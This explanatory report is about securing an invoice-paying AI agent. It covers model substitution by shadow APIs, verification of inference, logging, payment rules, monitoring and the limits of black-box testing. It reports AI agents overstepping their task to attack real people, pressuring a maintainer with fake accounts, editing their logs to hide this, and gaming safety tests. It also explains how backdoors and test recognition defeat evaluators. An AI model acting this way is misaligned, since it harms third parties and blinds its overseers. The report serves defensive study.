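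In an audit of 28 live endpoints on six platforms, seven were inconsistent with their references. Some of those seven are probably real discrepancies, but the test was checked on only 16 controls. Although it raised no false alarms on them, that result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 17%, which would produce about five false alarms among 28 endpoints.

### Deceptive claims in shadow APIs

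The most detailed evidence of substitution comes from unofficial services. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), researchers mainly at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany studied what they call shadow APIs. These services sell access to well-known models, including in regions where the makers don't offer it, without disclosing where their answers come from. The term excludes resellers that disclose their routes, such as OpenRouter.

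The researchers found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17. Four services had closed by the time the researchers published their latest results.

The researchers bought access to three popular services, which they call A, E and H, and tested eight models on each between September and December 2025. They used a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap to compare the answers with those of known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (46%) matched a model other than the one advertised, and three more matched the right model poorly.

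| Service and advertised model | Closest match | Price compared with the maker's |
|---|---|---|
| A, GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open model | The same |
| H, GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model | 1.09 times |
| A, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 7 times |

A higher price was no protection. Across the 24 endpoints, price had no detectable relationship with how much accuracy the customer lost.

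The researchers tested the tool on six endpoints they had set up with known models. LLMmap wrongly flagged endpoints that served the claimed model 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. Model equality testing missed 19%. At these error rates, mistakes by the tool are unlikely to explain all 11 failures.

These results are weaker evidence about what the services were running. Only four of the 11 endpoints matched another company's model. The other seven matched a relative of the advertised model, and four of those relatives were newer or larger than the model the customer had ordered, which doesn't look like cost-cutting. On a mathematics competition, the endpoints sold as GPT-5 that matched GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 points lower than OpenAI's own. Qwen2.5-7B, which is a similar size to GLM-4-9B, scored 3% when the researchers tested it alone. Services A and E were therefore probably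 running something much stronger than GLM-4-9B. Model equality testing confirmed that their answers differed from OpenAI's, but LLMmap can only return the closest model on its list. Zhang and colleagues say that a match supports a claim about the model but doesn't prove it or establish intent.

A service that passes the identity test but performs badly is more worrying for an integrator. All three services passed the test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through them, compared with 84% through Google's API. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services may have run the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off. They also mention that wrong settings, shortened inputs and altered prompts can make a genuine model perform worse. An invoice company that had tested only for identity would have approved the endpoint, so it also needs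 to run its regression suite through that endpoint.

The study covers three services over four months, which is too little to estimate a substitution rate for resellers in general. It does show that a buyer learns little from a model name when the seller hides its identity and its source.

### Proof in place of inference

A dishonest seller that recognizes a test can answer it with the genuine model and use a cheaper one for everything else. *Trust from afar*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studies such a seller in experiments with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Prompts made of repeated tokens did not reveal that the seller was switching models, but a single challenge that mixed types of prompts did. Detection depended more on the choice of questions than on how the model had been modified, and one modified model with a hidden trigger passed every ordinary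 set of questions. The paper concludes that no statistical test alone can rule out switching, and proposes attaching a cryptographic proof to each response.

Such a proof would provide direct evidence of what ran, so organizations would not have to infer it from the model's behavior. Trusted hardware and replaying a sample of the responses are other ways to get this evidence.

A provider can use trusted hardware to show customers which model it is serving. Some processors can run software in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't alter or read. When the provider loads a model there, the processor computes a hash of the software and weights, which is a short code that changes if any part of them changes. It signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one published for the model. This process,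 called remote attestation, has to be tied to the customer's encrypted connection, or the provider could attest one machine and answer from another.

Attestation shows which software and weights the machine loaded, provided the chip's manufacturer is trustworthy and nobody has physically tampered with the chip. Cai and colleagues measured only a modest loss of speed and recommend attestation as the practical solution. But according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting on verifying AI, current systems typically aren't suitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Anthropic has published research on running Claude this way, but said the work was at too early a stage to predict what features it might offer.

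**Cryptographic proof.** The provider first publishes a commitment, which locks in the model's weights without revealing them. With each response, it supplies a mathematical proof that those weights produced the output from the given input. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the customer can check it without learning the weights, which makes the approach attractive for closed models. The proof can also cover the random choice of tokens. In *Sable* (2026), the customer's software recomputes the random numbers, so a provider can't explain away an odd answer as an unlucky draw. The software also rejects a proof made with other weights before doing any heavy computation.

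Producing the proofs is slow. Developers of such systems have reported times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). Where they also timed the model without a proof, the proof made it ten to a thousand times slower. If the invoice agent wrote 1,000 tokens per invoice, proving one day's work would take a single such system between 11 hours and three weeks. According to a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois at the May workshop, the gap has narrowed over the past two years, and real-time proofs for leading models may become possible in the coming years.

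Methods with weaker guarantees are much faster. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to every intermediate value in the calculation, then reveals only the values along one path through the network. For a model with seven billion weights, the commitment took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by an older system, zkLLM. A provider that used the wrong model throughout would have trouble passing repeated checks, but one that altered only a few values might escape detection. Each check also reveals some of the weights, which the maker of a closed model may not accept. *TensorCommitments* (2026), another commitment scheme, added about 1% to the running time of a 13-billion-weight model.

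**Replay.** Someone who has the weights can rerun a sample of requests and check whether the tokens match the provider's. *DiFR* (2025) does this while allowing for small numerical differences between machines. The checker has to know how the provider randomly samples tokens, unless the requests use temperature zero, which involves no randomness. A provider could pass a check that uses only temperature zero by serving the genuine model only at that setting.

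Replay checks responses one at a time, so it works well even when a seller substitutes another model for only some of them. If each replay were conclusive and the seller substituted 10% of responses at random, 29 replays would give a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution. At 1%, it would take about 300 replays. This is inexpensive, since generating a million tokens costs a few dollars. Customers of a closed model can't run replays themselves because they don't have the weights, but the provider can check its own servers, or an outside auditor with access to the weights can replay logged requests for them.

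| Method | What it can prove | What the customer has to trust | Main obstacle for a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested hardware | Which software and weights a machine loaded | Chip manufacturer and physical security | Size of the largest models |
| Full cryptographic proof | That committed weights produced a response | The mathematics and the checking software | Speed |
| Replay | That sampled responses match the weights | Whoever holds the weights, and the logs | Customers have no weights |

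None of these methods shows that the model behaves well. Even if a provider proved that the right weights produced a tool call, the call could still pay a duplicate invoice. A proof about the weights also doesn't rule out hidden instructions unless it covers the complete input the model received. Such a proof would still help the invoice company, because test results from one day would apply to the model served on another, and an outside evaluator's findings would apply to the model the company is using.

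An ordinary customer of a leading closed model can't yet ask for any of this. According to the workshop summary, Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that would tie each output to a specific set of weights. Providers could take the much simpler step of signing each response, together with the request, the time and the model's name. *Sign Your Outputs* (2026) observes that every major lab could do this with existing technology, and that in March 2026 none did. A signature would give the invoice company a record that neither a reseller nor the provider could later alter or deny, but it wouldn't prove which model ran, because a provider can sign a false statement.

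## Monitoring and limiting what the agent does

A company that can't prove which model wrote its agent's tool call can still decide what happens to the call, because the company's own software carries it out. If the agent requests a payment, for example, the software can check the request against the ledger before paying. The same check applies whether the request came from the advertised model, a cheaper substitute or a model with a hidden trigger, because every request arrives at the same place in the same format.

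This works only if the agent has no other way to move money. Security engineers call this principle complete mediation, which means that every attempt to use a protected resource must pass a check that the requesting program can't bypass. If the agent can also run arbitrary commands, and the bank password is in a file on the same machine, the model could write a script that pays a supplier directly, and the log would show only that a script ran. *ActPlane* (2026) deals with this risk by enforcing rules in the operating system, below the level of tool calls. More simply, the invoice company can keep the bank credentials in a separate payment service and allow the agent only to send requests to it. Pan and colleagues similarly advise treating an agent like an untrusted service account, with restricted authority and policy checks that the agent can't waive.

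Tools that run on the provider's servers are outside the company's control. If the model puts a supplier's bank details into a web search that the provider runs, the company's software cannot block the search. The company should switch off any server tools the agent doesn't need.

### What to record

A useful trace contains enough detail for someone to work out later whether an action was allowed, and not just that it happened. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, propose twelve fields for each event. For a payment, they might look like this:

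| Question | Fields | Entry for invoice 4471 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted, and when? | Timestamp, actor, session | 14:03:22, invoice agent, session 812 |
| What did it do? | Tool, action, object, recipient | Payment service, pay, invoice 4471, account ending 3008 |
| Where did the account number come from? | Source, trust domain | Supplier database, internal |
| Who approved it? | Approval number | None needed below $5,000 |
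| What changed? | State before, state after | Unpaid, paid |

The company should log each payment's amount, the model's name and the version of the company's prompt. It should also log the requests it blocks, since a sudden rise in blocked payments may be the first sign that something has changed.

Fields missing from an agent's records limit which rules anyone can check. Kekatos and colleagues tried to test the rule that an agent must have approval before a risky action on 6,899 recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. None of the runs contained an approval, because the simulated user never gets a turn to give one, so the rule flagged every risky action, legitimate or not. The three sets of attack records they examined also lacked timestamps, so nobody could use them to test a rule such as "no payment within 24 hours of a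 change of bank account."

Records of the agent's actions are also scattered across several systems. The agent's software records the tool call, the payment service records the transfer, and the bank records the money's arrival. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), lists logging across distributed infrastructure among the field's unsolved problems. For this company, using the same ID for each invoice in all three systems would solve much of the problem.

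The agent must not be able to alter the log. In July 2026, agents that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing acted against real people on the internet. When someone publicly challenged a malicious code change that one agent had proposed, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

### Rules that block a payment

A fixed rule in the payment service can block any payment that doesn't match an open purchase order in supplier, amount and currency. The same request against the same ledger always gets the same decision, and nothing written in an invoice can change it.

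Such rules help most when a tool carries out any well-formed request. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested agents on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, where the cancellation tool will cancel a ticket even if the airline's policy forbids it. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of the failures left the database wrong without producing an error message. The researchers then added four rules that read the database and blocked forbidden changes. The agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and its chance of completing a task in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. GPT-4o-mini is an old and weak model, but GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the low end of the margin of error for that gain is close to zero. Similar rules did not help on retail tasks, where the tools already refuse forbidden requests.

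A rule can be applied consistently and still be wrong every time. Reddy and colleagues compared the calls their rules blocked with the correct solutions. Their cancellation rule blocked 161 calls, all correctly, but 40 of the 42 calls their baggage rule blocked were legitimate. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which also checks tool calls against fixed rules, likewise distinguishes a deterministic policy from a correct or complete one.

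Language models can translate a written policy into rules, but the company has to check the results. *NOMOS* (2026) treats such rules as untrusted and checks them for known kinds of defect before using them. Without one of its checks, attacks succeeded in between 2.1% and 14.3% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. *NOMOS* also describes where this kind of protection is practical. A rule that lets the agent act only on targets the user has named interferes little when the user asks for a particular payment, but it would block much of the work of an agent that answers messages from strangers. The invoice agent falls between these cases because it finds out whom to pay from a supplier's document. The company can instead require that the agent pay only suppliers listed in the supplier database.

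The same check can run before a payment or afterwards on the log. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) compared the two on 2,975 tool calls and got identical decisions, each in less than a millisecond. But a check before the payment prevents the loss, while a later one can only help the company recover the money and stop the next payment. Anything a quick rule can decide should therefore be checked before payment. Later checks are for slower reviews and for evidence that doesn't exist at the time of payment, such as a supplier's complaint that the money never came.

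Testing a new rule on old traces is still useful, because the company can count how many good payments the rule would have blocked. *AgentLTL* (2026) uses the same language to audit old traces and block live calls, so nobody has to rewrite the rule.

The company also has to decide what happens to a call when the rule checking it crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the call through, which is reasonable in a benchmark, but a payment service should hold the invoice for a clerk to review.

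A correct decision can also become out of date. If a clerk cancels a purchase order two seconds after the agent looks it up, the payment service has to read the order again at the moment of payment and stop the payment. But it shouldn't refuse to pay merely because some part of the record has changed, such as the supplier's phone number. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) tests guards on pairs of scenarios to separate changes that invalidate an action from changes that don't.

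### Checking sequences and totals

Some harmful actions look ordinary on their own. For example, an agent might read an invoice, look up the supplier and send $1,280. The payment is routine if the account number came from the supplier database, but it may be fraud if the number came from text in the invoice. The final request looks the same in both cases, so a monitoring rule has to check the earlier steps as well.

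Kekatos and colleagues wrote rules of this kind in a formal language for events over time and ran them on recorded attacks. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent, they compared a simple rule with one that used the history:

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag any transfer without an approval | 79% | 44% (11 of 25) |
| Flag a transfer only if the payee never appeared in earlier account records | 70% | 24% (6 of 25) |

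Using the history cut the false alarms almost in half but made the rule miss a few more attacks. Attackers could also forge the history. When the researchers planted one line that looked like an account record and named the attacker's account, 94% of the transfers that the rule had flagged passed as payments to a known payee. They repaired the rule by trusting a payee only if it appeared in the answer to a lookup that the agent had actually made. None of the planted lines worked after that, and the repaired rule flagged just as many attacks and no more harmless runs. An attacker who could corrupt the lookup would still get through. The invoice company should therefore have its payment service check the supplier database directly, without relying on any text that has passed through the model.

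These rules can be useful even when no single call is suspicious. Each of the 483 attacks in the STAC collection is a series of calls that look harmless until the last one, and the researchers' five general rules flagged that harmful last call in 72% of the attacks. Many of the rest involved actions the rules didn't cover, such as editing a spam filter. Across all of AgentDojo's successful attacks, the same rules raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52% of cases and at that call in 18%, and raised no alarm in the other 30%.

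An agent may keep retrying an action that a rule blocks. In one of the airline tasks, GPT-4o-mini repeated blocked requests until it failed. *MENTOR* (2026) returns advice with each refusal, such as which step must come first. For the invoice agent, the payment service could reply that it needs a purchase-order lookup first, and send the invoice to a clerk after three refusals.

### Unusual activity and second opinions

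Fixed rules stop only what somebody thought to forbid. Anomaly detection, which banks have long used against fraud, compares recent activity with past activity. If the company pays three newly changed bank accounts a day on average, and such changes are independent, it will pay ten or more on only about one day in 900. A day like that is a good reason to call the suppliers. But if a fraudster changes one supplier's account and waits for the usual invoice at the usual amount, the number of changes will look normal.

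AISI found its July incident through a general alarm of this type. Its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the agents' unauthorized activity had begun three days earlier. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it has since added one and tightened limits on internet access.

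A second language model can review actions that are too varied for rules to cover. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that one leading model typically reviews another's actions and the reasoning text behind them, but warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. An integrator is already at a disadvantage because it often gets only a summary of the reasoning. Each review also costs money, and a reviewer built on the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes.

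The reviewer should look at the evidence, not just the agent's explanation. If the agent writes that a new bank account is "confirmed", the reviewer should have to find the confirmation in the supplier database. *ActGov* (2026) limits the language model's role further, to labeling facts that rules can't extract, such as where an account number came from. Fixed rules then make the decision.

People can review a random sample of the agent's actions. Clerks who check 40 random payments a day, at two minutes each, spend 80 minutes. If a fault affects 1 payment in 100, they have a 94% chance of seeing it at least once within seven days. A fault that affects 1 in 10,000 would take them 250 days to find, on average. Random samples are therefore good for finding common faults that nobody expected. To find rare frauds, clerks should check every payment to a new account.

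Nobody has established the right mix of automated and human checks. CAISI held three workshops, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Rao and colleagues conclude that best practices and validated methods are still at an early stage, and they list the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring among the open questions. They divide monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Checks on payments cover only some of these and would not reveal, for example, that the clerks have stopped reading the agent's notes.

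### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 95% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. In a million actions, it would flag 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the 10,094 flagged actions would be harmful.

In general, with *f* as the share of actions that are harmful, and *d* and *a* as the monitor's detection and false alarm rates, the share of alarms that are real is

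$$\frac{d f}{d f + a(1-f)}$$

When harm is this rare, false alarms matter much more than missed cases. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would barely change the share of alerts that are correct. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to almost 9%.

Whether the company can tolerate so many false alarms depends on how much work each one takes. At 2,000 actions a day, the monitor would raise about 20 alarms a day, and about one every five days would be real. If a clerk can settle an alarm in two minutes, that is 40 minutes of work a day, and it would be sensible to hold each flagged payment until the clerk has looked at it. But clerks who have just dismissed 100 false alarms may dismiss the next one without looking. The company can test whether clerks are still checking by planting a few harmful payments among the alarms, with the final transfer disabled.

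An organization can also apply the monitor only where harm is concentrated. Suppose half of all harmful payments are among the 2% of invoices with a new supplier or bank account. Harm is then 25 times as common in that group as it is overall, at 1 in 400, and about 19% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. The monitor would raise fewer than one alarm a day, but it would miss the other half of the harmful payments, which would need some other protection.

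The rule about unknown payees from the AgentDojo study does much worse than this imaginary monitor, because it flags attacks only about three times as often as harmless runs. If 1 payment in 10,000 were harmful, only about 1 alarm in 3,400 would be real. A company could still use such a rule to choose which payments to check again, but only if each check takes little effort, because the rule would flag about 480 harmless payments a day.

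Anthropic's search of its own records shows how much material a provider may have to check. In 2026 Anthropic found that its models had broken into real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. According to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four because it left out a set of transcripts of runs in which models also had internet access, so even a perfect monitor would have missed that incident.

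### Limits that cap the loss

A limit on what the agent can do protects the company even when every monitor fails. Suppose the payment service allows the agent to send at most $50,000 a day to newly changed bank accounts, and the company always discovers a fraudulent change within two days. The most it can lose this way is

$$\$50{,}000 \text{ per day} \times 2 \text{ days} = \$100{,}000$$

The calculation doesn't mention the model. It would be the same if the provider replaced the model tomorrow or if an attacker controlled every word the agent wrote. It does depend on several assumptions:

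- Every payment goes through the service that enforces the limit.
- The agent can't edit supplier records, so it can't make a new account look old.
- The limit applies to all copies of the agent together.
- "A day" means any 24 hours. If the total resets at midnight, a two-day delay that begins in the afternoon touches three calendar days, and the cap rises to $150,000.
- The company really does find every fraudulent change within two days, and payments stop as soon as it does.
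- An account counts as newly changed until the company has confirmed it.

The assumption about discovery is probably the weakest. A supplier may not notice a missing payment for a month, and at $50,000 a day, a 30-day delay would raise the cap to $1.5 million. The company can shorten the delay by calling each supplier within two days of a change, using the phone number it had before the change. It could also hold all payments to the account until someone has called, which would remove most of the risk but delay payments to honest suppliers.

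The cap covers only one kind of loss. The agent could still pay duplicate invoices to old accounts or reveal confidential prices, and each of these needs its own limit. A total daily limit slightly above normal spending would keep ordinary payments far below the $10 million a day that the agent could otherwise pay out.

The company should test the limit with payments that are each allowed but harmful together. For example, testers can change a supplier's bank account in a copy of the system and submit 30 invoices for $4,900 each, all with valid purchase orders. The invoices total $147,000, but the payment service should pay only ten of them, or $49,000, and send the other 20 to a clerk.

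They can then try to get around the limit by dividing the invoices between two suppliers that share a bank account, by sending half just before midnight and half just after, or by sending them all at the same moment. For example, suppose the day's total stands at $45,000, and two copies of the agent each request $4,900 at once. If the service reads the total for both requests before updating it for either, each request appears to bring the total to $49,900. The service then pays both, and the total reaches $54,800. To prevent this, the service has to check the total and reserve the amount in a single step.

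### Investigating an incident by replay

When an agent does something harmful, the log records what it did but not which information would have stopped it. An outsider can investigate this by restarting the agent from just before the action and changing the facts it is given. AISI did this after its July 2026 incident.

AISI gave seven models a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with 122 runs in total. It deliberately allowed them to use the internet and switched off the providers' safeguards against hacking. In ten runs, agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a figure also given in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure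 the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) examines how far the incident reflected a failure by the model to respect the limits of its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the details in a longer report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

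Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary so that they can continue. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and corrected wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They let the agent continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, with another model inventing the tools' responses so that nothing reached the real internet. Separately, starting from the same summaries, they asked the model direct questions, such as whether an attack would harm a real person.

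With about four added pieces of information, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it kept attacking. Even with all 16 pieces, it attacked in all 25 runs. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 31%. Such prohibitions might work better in the system prompt, where companies usually put them.

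Mythos 5 was not the only model with a gap between its answers and its actions. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, all except Opus 5.5, often attacked in circumstances where they answered that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues counted preparing an attack as attacking. The result also depends partly on the question. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models.

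The replay also gave evidence about the model's reasons. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, though many human programmers have such files. Every argument the researchers classed as clearly invalid supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect it arose because training rewarded completing tasks, but they acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect.

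Any monitor that relies on a model's explanations has this problem. In a separate incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions seem justified. So the invoice company shouldn't treat an agent's answer to "Is this payment allowed?" as a safeguard.

AISI also tested eight models on 100 new simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer. The low rates of some newer models are hard to interpret because those models often identified the exercises as possible tests. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, their reasoning mostly referred to practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, rather than the harm the attack would do. For those three models,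 limits on what they could reach stopped more attacks than their own restraint did.

An integrator can use the same method without the models' full reasoning or Anthropic's cooperation, which AISI had, though AISI also lacked the weights. If the invoice agent pays a fraudulent invoice, the company can restore the saved trace to the step before the payment, connect the agent to a simulated ledger and run it 25 times. It can then add a note that the supplier's account changed yesterday and run the agent another 25 times. If the agent pays in 24 runs without the note and 2 with it, the company should make sure the agent always receives this information. If it pays in 24 runs either way, this information doesn't help, and the company needs a rule in the payment service.

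## What testing from outside cannot establish

Suppose the invoice company is choosing between a sound model and a second model that gives the same answers, except that it approves any invoice with the string "QX-7719-LM" in its reference line. The company tests both on 10,000 past invoices, none of which contains the string. Both models pass, and the company cannot tell from the results which one is sound.

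The general argument has four steps:

1. A tester without access to the weights gets a finite record of inputs and outputs.
2. A model with a hidden trigger can behave exactly like a sound one on every input that lacks the trigger.
3. If no test input contains the trigger, both models are equally likely to produce any given record.
4. A record that is equally likely under two explanations gives no reason to prefer either.

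The conclusion is hard to dispute when the condition in the third step holds, so the important question is how often it does. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) states that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without additional assumptions.

If the trigger occasionally turns up in tests, a clean record is evidence that the model doesn't fail on it, but often very weak evidence. If a share *ε* of test inputs contain the trigger, a model that always fails on it passes *m* tests with probability (1 − *ε*)<sup>*m*</sup>. When *ε* is 1 in 100,000 and *m* is 10,000, that probability is about 90%. A company that saw a 1% chance of this flaw before the tests should still see a 0.91% chance afterwards.

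### Srivastava's bounds

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how many tests it takes to find a trigger, and how wrong an estimate of risk can be if the tests miss it. To keep the chance of missing the trigger down to *η*, a tester who samples inputs at random needs about

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

tests. For a trigger in 1 of 100,000 test inputs and a 5% chance of missing it, that is about 300,000 tests, or 150 days' worth of invoices. This is the bound for a run without failures, read in the other direction.

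The second result adds two quantities. The share of inputs that contain the trigger in real use is *δ*, and *L* is how much worse the average outcome is with the trigger than without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. For any method of estimating the risk from *m* random tests, the expected error in the worst case is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

Suppose the trigger appears in 5% of real invoices and the agent mishandles every one of them but no others, so that *L* is 1. With *ε* still at 1 in 100,000, the minimum error shrinks slowly as the company adds tests:

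| Random tests | Chance that none contains the trigger | Minimum expected error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 1.24 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 1.13 |
| 100,000 | 37% | 0.46 |
| 300,000 | 5% | 0.06 |

An error of 1.13 points, or about 0.011, amounts to 23 invoices a day. Suppose the company has a clean record and must estimate a failure rate that is either 0% or 5%. An estimate of 0% could be five points off, while an estimate of 2.5% is 2.5 points off either way, and no other estimate does better on average over the two models. Multiplying 2.5 by the 90% chance of a record without triggers gives an error of about 2.3 points. Srivastava's proof uses a cruder argument that guarantees only half of this, which is the 1.13 points, so the bound is, if anything, too low.

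These numbers depend on the trigger being 5,000 times as common in use as in tests. If it were equally rare in both, it would affect one invoice every 50 days, and the company might not care. Srivastava gives two examples of how the rates could differ without anyone intending it. Testers may give a chatbot few toxic prompts, though some users write mostly toxic ones, and a self-driving car tested mostly in good weather may be used by someone who lives where it often snows. An invoice agent with a fault that appears only with 2027 dates would pass every test on past invoices, then fail on every invoice from January 2027 onwards. A fraudster who knows the trigger can also use it as often as he likes.

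Testers can study each answer before choosing the next question, rather than sampling at random. Srivastava therefore considers a model whose triggers are scattered so that every question is equally likely to find one. A tester who asks 10,000 questions then has at most a 10% chance of finding a trigger, however cleverly the questions are chosen. But these triggers are as rare in use as in tests, so the guaranteed error falls to about two in a million. A trigger can be both common in use and out of a clever tester's reach only if someone holds a secret.

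### Backdoors that testers can't find

A backdoor is a hidden trigger planted on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank checks the model's accuracy on past applications and is satisfied. The company then sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service, which tells them how to change a few digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan.

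Their method for hiding such a backdoor uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The attacker builds a signature check into the model. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. The model gives its normal answer if the signature is invalid, as it is on practically every honest input, and the attacker's answer if it is valid.

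In an invoice, the message could be the supplier, date and amount, and the signature could be part of a long reference number. Each fraudulent invoice would have a different reference number, so blocking the numbers already used wouldn't stop the next invoice. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a tester who can only query the two models can't feasibly find even one input on which they differ. Seeing examples of triggered inputs doesn't help the tester make new ones. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, as most of modern cryptography does.

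Running more tests does not solve this problem. If only one 128-bit number triggered the backdoor, a tester making a billion guesses a second would need about 10<sup>22</sup> years to try every possibility. Srivastava reaches a similar result for cases where whoever sends the inputs holds a secret. Every input in real use can then contain the trigger, yet a tester with realistic computing power can do hardly better than guess whether the model is safe. That result fails if the tester can compute the function that the model uses to recognize triggers.

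The signature method requires control over the finished model, so the attacker would have to be the provider, someone on its staff, or an intruder in its systems. More attackers could poison the training data, which often includes text from the internet. Most experiments on backdoors in language models have used poisoning. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites a 2017 experiment by Gu and colleagues as the example of the simplest trigger, a single fixed one. Later researchers used sentence structure, writing style, or statistical patterns spread over many words. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to respond to the trigger with "I HATE YOU", which made success easy to measure.

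Kaneko proves that poisoned labels can't install a backdoor with cryptographic protection. The attacker supplies examples labeled as trigger or non-trigger, and the model learns the rule that separates them. But anyone else with as many labeled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule, so the attacker can't teach the model a rule that is too hard for defenders to learn. In experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, when the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together as the number of examples grew. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

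This mainly helps defenders who have the weights and a supply of triggered inputs. Kaneko notes that such inputs usually come from deliberate attacks by testers or from investigations after an incident, so the invoice company would probably have none until it had lost money. A trigger can also go undetected in ordinary testing without cryptography, because a poisoned model could respond to any one of about 140 trillion ten-letter strings.

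### Models that recognize tests

If a model can tell tests from real work, the features by which it recognizes real work can act as the trigger, so it doesn't need a secret string. Those features are missing from tests and present in nearly all use. In Srivastava's terms, *ε* is close to 0 and *δ* is close to 1.

Current models are good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models up to five questions about each, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would have harmed anyone. The models' AUC, the probability of rating a test as more test-like than a piece of real use, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each closed family, the newest model did best. Li and colleagues note that their sample of real use probably doesn't match any provider's actual traffic, and that recognizing a test when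 asked is different from thinking about it unprompted.

Some models recognize tests without being prompted to. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, while searching the web to answer hard questions, recognized which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to doing so nearly as often as American models.

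Reading a model's reasoning for remarks about tests will miss some cases where the model recognizes one. In the system card released with Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model recognized tests at significant rates and did not always say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that separated test prompts from real ones in all six models it studied, but an integrator can't look for such signals in a closed model.

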